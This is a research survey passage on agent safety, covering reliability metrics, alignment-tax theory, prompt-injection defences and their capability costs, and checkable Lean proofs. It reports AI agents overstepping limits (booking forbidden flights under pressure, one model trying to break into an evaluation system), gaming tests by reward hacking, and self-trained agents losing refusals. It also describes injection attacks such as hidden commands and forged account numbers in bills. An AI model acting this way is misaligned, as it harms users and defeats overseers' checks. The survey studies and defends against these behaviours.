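- **Consistency:** whether the agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- **Robustness:** whether it copes with rewording, new formats and faulty tools.
- **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence is a good guide to its success.
- **Safety:** how often it breaks the rules of the task, and how serious the violations are.

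If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An email agent scores 1 if it pays a particular bill in all five runs, and 0.36 if it pays it in only four. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, so a high score shows only that the agent's results are predictable. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. Rabanser and colleagues leave the safety score out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare disaster.

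Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially while overall reliability rose only a little. The reliability gain was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The formula may be partly responsible, since a weak model that always fails a task counts as consistent and becomes less so when it begins to succeed sometimes. Many models also handled a broken tool better than a harmless rewording of a request.

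Recent models broke the rules much less often, and the most capable model from each company complied best. Calibration also improved noticeably. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation but became rarer.

This result is limited in two ways. Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" to mean only the consequences of mistakes in legitimate work, not attacks or misdirected goals. They also think the uneven progress suggests that developers deliberately trained for calibration and safety. If so, even these gains didn't follow automatically from capability, which is the same objection the commenter raised against *Safetywashing*.

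### Safety under pressure

A rule is easier to follow when it doesn't get in the way of the goal. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, studied what happens when an agent can't easily reach its goal within the rules. In one scenario, a user urgently needs to be in Tokyo by 9 a.m., and the agent must not book air travel. It finds that the fastest train arrives five hours late. After several more attempts, it reasons that the strict policy leads to failure and books a flight "as an exception". When the request contains no signs of urgency and the agent again finds no workable option, it apologises and refuses.

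The researchers built such conflicts into three existing agent benchmarks and a medical scenario. They measured the share of rules each agent followed and, separately, how often it reached its goal. When no permitted solution existed, they also counted a well-explained refusal as reaching the goal.

| Model | Rules kept, low pressure | Rules kept, high pressure | Proportion lost | Goals reached, low to high pressure |
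|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 24% | 13.1% to 9.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 28% | 12.2% to 11.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 8% | 48.1% to 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 23% | 60.9% to 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 32% | 66.3% to 58.5% |

Jiang and Tang conclude that advanced reasoning speeds up the decline. They had GPT-4o read each agent's written reasoning and score, from 0 to 5, how far it tried to justify getting around a rule. The scores ranged from 1.6 for Qwen3-8B to 4.6 for GPT-4o itself. Asking GPT-4o to review its own plans slightly increased its losses.

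The table supports that conclusion only in part. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost the most percentage points, but they started with higher scores. GPT-4o lost about the same proportion of its score as Qwen3-8B. Llama-3-70B had a higher score for rationalising than either Qwen model but lost the least. Qwen3-32B lost slightly less when it reviewed its own plans. Even under high pressure, the two strongest models followed more rules than the other three did under low pressure.

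In this comparison, the stronger models were safer at any given level of pressure, but they still became less safe as the pressure rose. That is a serious problem for anyone who tests an agent only under easy conditions. All five models are now old, and we can't tell from these results whether newer ones are less affected by pressure.

### Cheating

Agents that understand better what their users want may not cheat less. An agent cheats, or "reward hacks" as developers call it, when it gets a good score by a route that the task doesn't allow, for instance by altering the program that marks its work. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, argued that misunderstanding wasn't the cause. The models showed that they knew users wouldn't want the behaviour, and disavowed it when asked, but cheated anyway.

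AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, reached a compatible result in 2026. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes tests in which models had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking a simulated system, within set limits. The five models tested came from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. All five sometimes tried to cheat, and AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less. It infers that how developers train a model has a large effect. Five models are too few to rule out a modest trend, and the institute's automated monitor may have missed some attempts.

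In an incident resembling the Tokyo case, the institute accidentally made a task impossible by misconfiguring it. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service on the open internet to try to get into the institute's evaluation system. The attempt did no damage, but the institute says it could have succeeded against a less secure system.

In December 2026, Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public comparison of models called the Frontier Hazard Tracker. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives cheating rates across 25 scenarios:

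| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest of these rates is nearly 80 times the lowest. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. Differences in training explain this better than capability does, though the tracker doesn't isolate them. Both companies make some of the most capable models, but in the British results, their more capable models don't tend to cheat less.

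The models' ranking also depends on the hazard. Two other Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, ranked highest for resistance to hostile instructions hidden in text an agent reads. A developer can therefore do well on one kind of safety but not on others, so a single ranking of "safe" models is misleading.

### When agents modify themselves

Models differ in more than capability, so comparing them can't isolate its effect on safety. Agents that improve themselves allow a closer comparison, because researchers can test the same agent before and after it changes. One example is SEAgent, the computer-operating agent mentioned earlier, which completed more unsafe tasks after modifying itself. It trains on tasks chosen to match its recent failures. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original agent refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing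 sites. After training itself, it carried out such instructions and no longer avoided the sites.

New training may make agents less safe by overwriting old safety training, as SafeWork-R1's developers had observed. Shao and colleagues found that safety fell gradually over 200 steps of self-training in other models, but they also found a large loss in an agent whose underlying model didn't change. They had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a set of programming tasks for three rounds and keep notes on successful strategies. Without the notes, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With them, it refused 54.4%, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

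Agents can also learn the wrong lesson from real successes stored in their memory. A customer-service agent, for example, might learn that refunds earn good feedback and start offering them to people who haven't asked. In another experiment, the researchers gave seven leading models records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the action that had worked best in the past at the expense of the people they were serving. GPT-5 consistently did so least often, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most susceptible despite its strong capabilities.

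An agent can even become unsafe without changing. Suppose the email agent checks with the bank before every payment that it still has permission. To save time, a revised version stores the answer and checks again only when the user's settings change. It passes every test. Later, the bank starts letting a joint account holder withdraw permission too. Such a withdrawal doesn't change the user's settings, so the agent keeps making payments after it has lost permission.

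In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately created failures of this kind. They had language models repeatedly edit small access-control programs, mostly to make them more efficient, and then introduced a new way for permission to lapse. Of 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited, 22 now acted without permission, although all had passed the original tests. The unedited programs and those edited by Qwen3 Coder remained correct, while those edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to fail at work they were allowed to do.

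In a further experiment with 48 series of edits, a system that picked its program by old test scores kept an unsafe program in 22 of them, although a correct one was always available. When the researchers updated the scores under the new rules, the system chose a correct program in all 48, though only 43 were fully correct on a separate set of tests. Rejecting bad revisions wasn't enough, because if every revision failed and the system kept its current program by default, the faulty program continued to run. The system had to return to an earlier version that passed the current tests, or stop. In the main experiment, agents with these protections still saved over 43% in running costs, not counting the cost of the tests.

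This is a problem for the induction argument of Sun and colleagues, in which an unchanged agent stays safe. The email agent's safety depends on the bank's rules as well as its own code, so it can become unsafe without any update. Their plan to restore a trusted earlier version is still sensible, as long as someone tests that version under current conditions.

### Fewer failures per action, more failures per job

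People tend to give more capable agents more to do, which can cancel a gain in safety. *Beyond the Leaderboard* cites METR's estimate that the length of tasks leading agents can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every seven months since 2019. Longer tasks usually require more actions, and each action is a chance for something to go wrong.

Suppose the email agent's chance of a harmful failure falls from 1 in 1,000 actions to 1 in 2,000. The user therefore has it run the accounts for a month, which takes 1,000 actions, instead of giving it one batch of bills at a time, which takes 100. If each action fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in n actions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

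| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure per action | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Actions per job | 100 | 1,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure per job | 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10% | 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39% |
| Average number of failures per job | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The agent is twice as safe per action but about four times as likely to cause harm over a whole job. To keep the risk per job at its old level, the failure rate per action would have to fall in proportion to the increase in the length of the job, to about 1 in 10,000.

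The independence assumption matters a good deal. Real failures often come in clusters, as when an agent misunderstands its instructions at the start and then gets everything wrong. In the extreme case where either all the actions in a job fail or none do, the chance of a bad job would fall from 0.1% to 0.05%, although the bad jobs would be much worse. The average number of failures per job rises fivefold with or without the assumption.

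A fair comparison also uses equal amounts of work. Over ten jobs of the old size, the old agent would have had a 63% chance of at least one failure, so a user who needed all 1,000 actions anyway is better off with the new agent. The danger comes from work that nobody would have given to the old agent.

TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's similar view that the target rate of cheating should be very close to 0%, because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. AISI expects more capable models to find ways of cheating that do more damage and are harder to detect, so the consequences could worsen even if the rate of cheating stayed constant.

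### What capability brings and what it leaves out

Developers who want a more capable agent have to reduce failures that also spoil the task, which would explain much of this evidence. These failures include misreading an invoice, refunding the wrong amount and misunderstanding a request, and better models do seem to make fewer of them. Models' knowledge of ethics and common dangers improves for much the same reason.

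Other harms leave the task complete, or help to complete it. An agent may look more successful if it breaks a rule to meet a deadline, alters the program that marks its work or skips a permission check. Developers who train only for success have no reason to remove such behaviour and may reinforce it. These harms need their own tests and training. So does resistance to attackers, which wasn't reliably better in more capable models. Knowledge that helps to make weapons is harder still to control, because it is itself a capability and grows with the rest unless developers suppress it.

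The explanation has exceptions. An agent that succeeded every time would be more useful than one that succeeds four times in five, yet consistency has hardly improved. Developers may therefore fail to solve a problem even when they have a commercial reason to solve it.

Safety requires separate work, but this does not mean that greater capability makes agents less safe. GPT-6.2 Astra is among the most capable models available and had the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker. If the bank replaced the model in its email agent with a stronger one, it could reasonably expect fewer misread invoices. It would still have to retest whether the agent keeps to its spending limit when paying an overdue bill would mean exceeding it.

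## How much capability does an agent give up to be safe?

Suppose the bank's retest goes badly, and the stronger agent sometimes exceeds its spending limit to pay an overdue bill. The bank can add a safeguard, but that safeguard will probably block some legitimate payments too. That loss would be an alignment tax. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference page on a forum where people discuss AI risk, describes two extremes. With no tax, a safe system works as well as an unsafe one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe one. With the maximum tax, making a system safe leaves it useless. (Keeping an agent's answers and reasoning easy to check has costs of its own, the legibility and monitorability taxes.)

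The first measurements came from chat models trained on human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, recounts that Ouyang and colleagues reported only "minimal regressions" on language tasks in 2022, while Huang and colleagues found in 2025 that safety training harmed reasoning more than other abilities. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites earlier research finding that such training also makes a model's answers less varied and its confidence a poorer guide to whether it is right. The loss of variety matters little for an email agent, but the agent does need to recognise when it is unsure, for example about an invoice.

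The 2024 LessWrong post *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that making AI safer can also make it more capable, and the fixed-rule guardrails in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* are an example. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that studies of the alignment tax have measured several different things. It concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together and not assume that a loss is unavoidable.

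### Safety and capability as directions

Young, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, may have been the first to define the tax mathematically. A language model represents the text it is working on as a list of thousands of numbers, which defines a point in a space with as many dimensions. Young assumes that one direction in this space corresponds to safety and another to a capability, such as reasoning. Safety training moves the point, and developers usually limit how far it moves by penalising the model for drifting far from its original behaviour. Young calls this limit the budget, B.

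The safety gain, ΔS, is how far the move goes in the safety direction. The change in capability, ΔC, is how far it goes in the capability direction. If the angle between the two directions is α, the most safety that developers can gain for a given change in capability is

ΔS = ΔC·cos α + sin α·√(B² − ΔC²)

The formula follows from Pythagoras's theorem. If the move covers a distance ΔC in the capability direction, it can cover at most √(B² − ΔC²) at right angles to that direction. The safety direction has a component cos α along the capability direction and a component sin α at right angles to it. Multiplying each distance by the matching component and adding the results gives ΔS. The first term is the safety gained or lost through the change in capability, and the second is the safety that developers can gain with the rest of the budget.

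The following table gives the largest possible safety gain when B = 1.

| Angle between safety and capability | Capability falls by 0.5 | Capability stays the same | Capability rises by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.0 |
| 90° | 0.87 | 1.0 | 0.87 |
| 120° | 1.0 | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| 180° | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

At 60°, progress toward one goal also advances the other. Developers who raise capability by 0.5 can gain 1.0 in safety, compared with 0.87 if they keep capability fixed, so the tax is negative. But improving capability also uses up the budget, and once the capability gain passes 0.87, developers can gain less safety than if they had kept capability fixed.

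At 120°, the goals conflict. Developers can gain 1.0 in safety only by giving up 0.5 in capability. If they raise capability by 0.5 instead, the most safety they can gain is 0.5.

At 90°, developers can gain as much safety as the budget allows without losing any capability. Young says that the trade-off vanishes at this angle, but developers still can't have the full gain in both, since raising capability by 0.5 reduces the largest possible safety gain from 1.0 to 0.87.

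### A tax rate without a sign

Young defines the tax rate for a single capability as cos²α, where α is the angle between the safety direction and that capability's direction inside the model. The rate is meant to let developers predict, before they train a model, which abilities safety training will damage. They would locate these directions and calculate the angle for each capability.

Squaring the cosine removes its sign, so the tax rate doesn't show whether the capability helps safety or conflicts with it, which is what most people want to know about a tax. The cosine is 0.5 at 60° and −0.5 at 120°, but the tax rate is 0.25 at both angles. Reporting the cosine itself would solve this. Developers can still use the tax rate to calculate how much safety they lose by keeping capability exactly the same. At either angle, the largest safety gain is then B·√(1 − 0.25), or about 0.87B.

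The same problem affects Young's reading of the extreme cases. At 0° the formula reduces to ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together by equal amounts. The hard case is 180°, where ΔS = −ΔC. Young instead describes an angle near 0° as the hardest problem in alignment, where every gain in safety requires giving up nearly as much capability. Young's separate result on negative taxes agrees with the formula.

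Young's examples suggest how the mistake may have arisen. In one, writing persuasively and writing manipulatively probably draw on the same skills, such as guessing what a reader believes. ΔS is defined as a gain in safety, so its direction has to point away from manipulation, and the angle in this example is closer to 180°. If the "safety" direction pointed towards manipulation instead, an angle of 0° would be a problem, because removing the danger would remove the skill.

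### What larger models might change

Young divides the tax rate into a part that larger models could reduce and a part that they couldn't. The reducible part arises because a model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for unrelated concepts overlap by accident. Two random directions in a space of d dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/d, so m capabilities unrelated to safety add about m/d to the tax rate. For 100 such capabilities in a model with 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.024, and doubling the dimensions would halve it. This part wouldn't shrink if the number of capabilities grew as fast as the number of dimensions.

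The irreducible part comes from the tasks themselves. Someone who knows enough chemistry to do advanced work also knows a lot about making dangerous compounds, and a larger model won't separate the two. To tell which kind of overlap a capability has, Young proposes measuring its tax rate in larger and larger models of the same family. If the rate keeps falling, the overlap was accidental. If it levels off, Young would call it a fundamental trade-off. But the rate has no sign to show whether the overlap hurts or helps safety, so a rate that levels off at 0.25 might equally mean that the capability will always help.

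Young presents this as a prediction that others can test, and doesn't count its agreement with earlier experiments as evidence, because many other theories would fit them too. The theory assumes that safety and capabilities correspond to directions in the model's internal space. This assumption has some support in simple cases, such as whether a model refuses a request, but if it fails elsewhere, the angle won't describe the trade-off. Even where it holds, the formula is only reliable for small changes. A large change may rotate the directions, so an angle that developers measure before training may be wrong by the end of it.

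Two other limits of the theory matter more for agents. It takes the safety direction as given, so if someone chose the wrong direction, a model could move a long way along it and be no safer. It also describes average behaviour, whereas an attacker looks for the one message that works. Young expects that safety against attackers requires giving up more capability. Many defences for agents change only the software around the model. The formula doesn't apply to these defences, so experiments are needed to measure how much capability they give up.

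### Planning before reading

Most of the relevant experiments concern prompt injection, in which someone hides commands in the material an agent reads. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can reliably resist it. They recommend making agents less general, so that once an agent has read untrusted material, that material cannot trigger any harmful action.

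They describe six designs that achieve this, some much stricter than others. In the strictest, the agent only chooses from a fixed menu of actions and never sees the results. An email agent of this kind could open the right payment page but couldn't read a bill. A less strict agent makes a complete plan before it reads anything. If its user asks it to send the day's schedule to the boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. A command hidden in the calendar can't add a step or change the recipient, though it could still alter the text of the message. In another design, suited to large numbers of documents, a separate model reads each file and may answer only one narrow question, such as whether the file is an invoice. A malicious file can at most make that answer wrong.

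CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), takes planning in advance much further. It works as follows:

1. A planning model sees the user's request but none of the untrusted material. It writes a short program for the whole task.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and operates the tools.
3. When the program needs something from an email or web page, a second, quarantined model reads the page and extracts it. This model can't use tools, and the planning model never sees what it extracts.
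4. The interpreter labels each piece of information with its origin and with who may read it. Before every tool call, it checks these labels against a set of security policies.

The labels are necessary because, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, separating the two models protects the agent's choice of actions but not the data it uses. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay an emailed electricity bill. The planning model writes a program that opens the bill, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment. If the bill contains a hidden command to forward the user's mailbox, the agent won't do it, because the program has no such step. But a forger could change the account number on the bill, and the quarantined model might extract the false one. The label shows that the number came from an email, so a policy can block the payment unless the account is on the user's list of approved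 accounts.

This protection rules out some legitimate work. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that designs of this kind can't do tasks in which the untrusted material specifies the actions. For example, one task in the AgentDojo benchmark is to read a file of notices from the landlord and follow the instructions precisely. The planning model can't write the program without seeing the notices, but a system that took its actions from them would also follow a forged notice.

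### The measured cost of CaMeL

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss of capability from using CaMeL on AgentDojo as "comparatively modest" and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Other researchers have measured much larger losses. In *AGENTSYS* (2026), Wen, Xiao and colleagues tested an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Without attacks, it completed 63.5% of AgentDojo's tasks with no defense and 30.0% with CaMeL.

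*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with five models on 57 of the AgentDojo tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed without and with CaMeL, again with no attacks.

| Model | All tasks | Banking | Workplace messaging | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2 → 52.6 | 62.5 → 43.8 | 95.2 → 42.9 | 70.0 → 70.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2 → 40.4 | 56.3 → 43.8 | 95.2 → 23.8 | 55.0 → 55.0 |
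| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2 → 28.1 | 43.8 → 37.5 | 81.0 → 23.8 | 60.0 → 25.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7 → 26.3 | 56.3 → 43.8 | 76.2 → 28.6 | 65.0 → 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5 → 38.6 | 93.8 → 37.5 | 95.2 → 19.0 | 80.0 → 60.0 |

CaMeL reduced agents' capability by 25 to 51 percentage points, but attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time with every model, even when the researchers adapted them to the defence. The adapted attacks succeeded 52% of the time against undefended GPT-4o-mini.

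The results only partly support the idea that better models lose less capability when defended. GPT-5.4-mini lost the least and GPT-4o-mini lost considerably more, but DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the most successful model without a defence, lost the most. Success without a defence may not predict the loss well, because CaMeL needs a model that can write a complete program for a task before seeing any of the data.

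Differences between tasks were at least as large. Two models lost nothing on the travel tasks, while all five lost more than 45 points on the messaging tasks. Ma and colleagues also sorted the tasks by how much the user leaves open. The request fully specifies what to do in 13 of the 20 travel tasks but in none of the 21 messaging tasks. In a typical messaging task, the agent must invite a new colleague whose address is on a web page.

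This classification also helps separate the unavoidable loss of capability from the rest. The choice of action depends on outside material in only four of the 57 tasks. Even if CaMeL failed all four and the undefended agent completed them, that would account for only seven percentage points of the loss. Most of the loss must have other causes, such as faulty programs or policies that reject legitimate information. Developers may be able to fix these without weakening the protection.

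### Reading in isolation

Wen and colleagues designed AgentSys to avoid most of this loss. Its main agent can decide each step as it goes, rather than writing a complete program. Before it uses a tool, for example to read an email, it specifies exactly which items it wants back, such as an amount and a due date. A temporary worker agent reads the raw email and returns only those items, so the main agent never sees the email.

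Before a worker takes an action of its own that could change something, a checking model compares the action with the user's request, without seeing the email. The system skips this check for less risky actions. If the checking model rejects the action, the system deletes anything in the email that reads like an instruction and lets the worker try again, up to a fixed number of times.

In the test where CaMeL reduced the agent's success rate to 30.0%, AgentSys scored 64.4%, slightly above the undefended agent's 63.5%. AgentSys also reduced the success rate of the benchmark's standard attacks from 30.7% to 0.8%. Wen and colleagues attribute the better performance to AgentSys's shorter memory. An ordinary agent keeps everything it reads, and they found its success rate dropped from 44% on short tasks to 19% on long ones.

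Their other tests only partly support this explanation. When they removed the isolation and kept the other parts, success fell to 62.5%, as expected. But with the isolation alone, it was only 56.1%, lower than with no defence. The overall improvement also amounts to less than one extra task out of 97. The result is better evidence that a defence can leave the success rate almost unchanged than that this one raised it.

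AgentSys looks far better than CaMeL on these two measures, but neither measure covers verifiability. CaMeL's planning model never reads the email, so nothing written in it can add an action to the program. An outsider can also read both the program and the policies. AgentSys relies on language models to recognise bad actions, and the items a worker returns can still contain an attacker's words. Its 0.8% rate was measured on certain attacks and is not a guarantee. A company that has to prove to an auditor what its agent can't do might reasonably choose CaMeL.

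### Filters that delete too much

A filter is simpler to install than either system. One such filter, PIGuard, is a small classifier that scores each sentence an agent is about to read and deletes the suspicious ones. Ma and colleagues added it to an agent built on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a more powerful model than the five in the table. The agent then completed 54.4% of ordinary tasks, down from 89.5% without the filter.

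The filter lowered the agent's capability by 35 points and stopped all of the benchmark's standard attacks. But attacks that the researchers adapted to the filter succeeded 8.2% of the time, more often than the standard attacks had succeeded against the same agent with no filter.

Ma and colleagues explain that such filters also delete harmless text that the agent needs. The damage depended greatly on the type of task. PIGuard did not reduce the five other models' performance on the banking tasks. On the travel tasks, each of the five completed at least 55% without PIGuard but no more than 25% with it.

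Even the ranking of two defences can change with the tasks. Progent limits an agent's permissions to what the user's request seems to require. ROPE, developed by Ma and some of the same colleagues, blocks a sensitive action if a key detail, such as the recipient, came from untrusted material. The table shows how much capability an agent built on GPT-4o-mini lost with each defence on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks in software development, shopping and daily life.

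| Defence | Tasks completed, AgentDojo | Tasks completed, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 46.7% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 6.7% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 43.3% |

On AgentDojo, Progent appears to reduce the agent's capability less than ROPE does, but the difference is only two tasks. On AgentDyn, Progent makes the agent almost useless, while ROPE still reduces its capability only slightly. A developer who measured the loss only on AgentDojo would not have foreseen this.

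### Training a model to ignore commands

Another approach is to train the model itself to treat outside material as information, not as instructions. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this by adjusting a model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words it draws on. Training sets how much weight each head gives to text that the surrounding software has marked as untrusted. This adds only 46,080 adjustable numbers to Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 349 million for SecAlign, an earlier training method.

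On four agent benchmarks, both methods made attacks much less successful, in most cases with little or no loss of usefulness. Shilov and colleagues also gave the models standard tests with no attacks or untrusted text, including MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In some versions, the model first sees one or more worked examples.

| Test | Llama-3.3-70B | With SecAlign | With Heads of Security |
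|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, no examples | 84.5% | 84.5% | 85.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, no examples | 67.8% | 68.6% | 67.9% |
| MMLU-Pro, five examples | 56.3% | 16.1% | 54.8% |
| GSM8K, no examples | 93.0% | 92.2% | 92.9% |
| GSM8K, one example | 93.7% | 2.0% | 93.2% |

Each method raised some scores, though by less than a point. SecAlign seems to cause no loss of capability when the prompt contains no worked examples, but adding a single example reduces its mathematics score from 92.2% to 2.0%. Shilov and colleagues suspect that SecAlign's training, which used only single questions and answers, taught the model habits that fail in any other format. They also found that once untrusted text had appeared in a conversation, the SecAlign model followed far fewer of its user's instructions. This would be a serious problem for an email agent, which constantly reads untrusted text.

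Heads of Security avoided most of these losses and was also harder to defeat. On GPT-OSS-20B, another of the models tested, the strongest of one group of adapted attacks succeeded 97% of the time with no defense, 85% with SecAlign and 10% with Heads of Security. Attackers with full access to the model could still reach a 50% success rate by using about three times as much computing power as they needed against the undefended model.

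### Who pays

Safety measures can lower an agent's success rate, but they can also create work for people. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a system that requires a person to approve actions with a large potential impact. The system also records what an agent has done during a session and blocks dangerous combinations of actions. For example, an agent may have permission to read bank statements and send email, but it can't read a statement and then email a stranger unless the user's stated task covers both.

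Muruaga tested the system with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 combinations of an AgentDojo task and an attack. When nobody was available to approve actions, the share of user tasks the agent completed was 13.9 percentage points lower than without the system. When a simulated person approved actions, the drop was 8.6 points. Approvals reduced the drop from 18.8 points to 10.0 in banking and eliminated it in travel.

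The agent recovered 5.3 points overall, but this required somebody to read and answer its requests. The simulated person who did so was never busy or careless. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that real people who are tired or overloaded may approve unsafe actions, which could later cause harm.

Developers also have to do extra work. Muruaga's system uses little computing time, with 99% of its checks taking at most 0.24 milliseconds on an otherwise idle machine, but someone had to write its rules separately for each type of work. The office tasks, with 32 tools, needed 15 forbidden combinations. CaMeL also requires policies for each setting, and Ma and colleagues left it out of their AgentDyn tests because writing them would have taken so much work. A large bank can spread the cost of writing rules over millions of customers, but a small firm with an unusual set of tools can't.

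Whether a defence is worth its cost also depends on how much an attack would do. Suppose that each completed job is worth £2 to the user of an email agent, and that one job in 1,000 involves an attack. In the test by Wen and colleagues, CaMeL reduced the share of completed jobs by 33.6 percentage points, which would cost the user about 67p per job. It also prevented the 30.7% of attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Dividing one by the other, CaMeL is worth having if the average successful attack does more than about £2,200 of damage:

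(0.336 × £2) ÷ (0.307 × 0.001) ≈ £2,200

The comparison with AgentSys is much less favourable to CaMeL. AgentSys completes more of the jobs, by 34.4 percentage points, and lets through 0.8% of attacks, so CaMeL's extra protection is worth it only if an attack does at least about £88,000 of damage. A household would choose AgentSys, but a company that pays large invoices might choose CaMeL, especially since attackers could find better methods than those in the test.

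In these sums, the same person bears both the fraud losses and the unpaid bills. If the bank refunds its customers for fraud, a customer notices only the unpaid bills and will want the weaker defence, while the bank will want the stronger one, even if both accept every measurement.

### Giving up a dangerous skill

The defences discussed so far are meant to preserve an agent's ordinary abilities, and any loss is a side effect. Sometimes, though, the ability is what makes the agent dangerous. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

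On that test, the loss of capability was the purpose of the change, so a smaller loss would have meant less safety. The case resembles Young's chemistry example, in which the same knowledge is both useful and dangerous. The change makes the model less useful to people such as security specialists, who use hacking skills to find weaknesses before criminals do, while most of the people who benefit will never use the model.

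The sacrifice was also small compared with Moonshot's progress. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 9.5 points lower on the same hacking test than the version Moonshot could have released, but 48 points higher than the company's previous model, which scored 33%.

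## What does it cost to keep an agent's work and reasoning checkable?

Making an agent easier to check can reduce its capability, but in mathematics checkability and capability have recently risen together. The effect depends on who or what does the checking. A proof doesn't have to be easy to follow if ordinary software can check it. An answer that a person or a weaker model has to follow must be simpler, and agents have lost accuracy by simplifying their answers. Monitoring an agent's reasoning also takes extra resources, mostly computing power.

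### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step. Rewriting a published proof this way, which is called formalising it, is slow for people because published proofs skip obvious steps and rely on centuries of earlier results. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In 2024, mathematicians at Imperial College London began formalising a proof of it, which they expected to take years.

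In August 2026, dozens of agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that they wrote 13 million lines of Lean and produced about six billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project. The successful attempt used a platform that mapped which statements depended on which, so that many agents could work at once. According to Anthropic's technical account, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people sometimes suggested priorities but wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem.

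Two months later, the company Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The work exposed many small errors in the published arguments, as well as 34 notable problems that the team had to resolve.

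People had already proved both theorems, so nearly all of this effort went into making the proofs checkable. That work needed very capable agents, but it is starting to take fewer tokens. A Russian news report, *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), describes a second run in which 1,000 agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours, using a third as many tokens as the first run. They had a head start, though, because Anthropic gave them 59 intermediate statements to prove and 47 proved lemmas from the first run.

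Capability and verifiability don't conflict when agents write proofs in Lean, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Lean's kernel, a small program, applies fixed rules to each step and accepts or rejects it. This check doesn't depend on understanding the proof or trusting its author, so agents can use any valid method without making the result harder to check.

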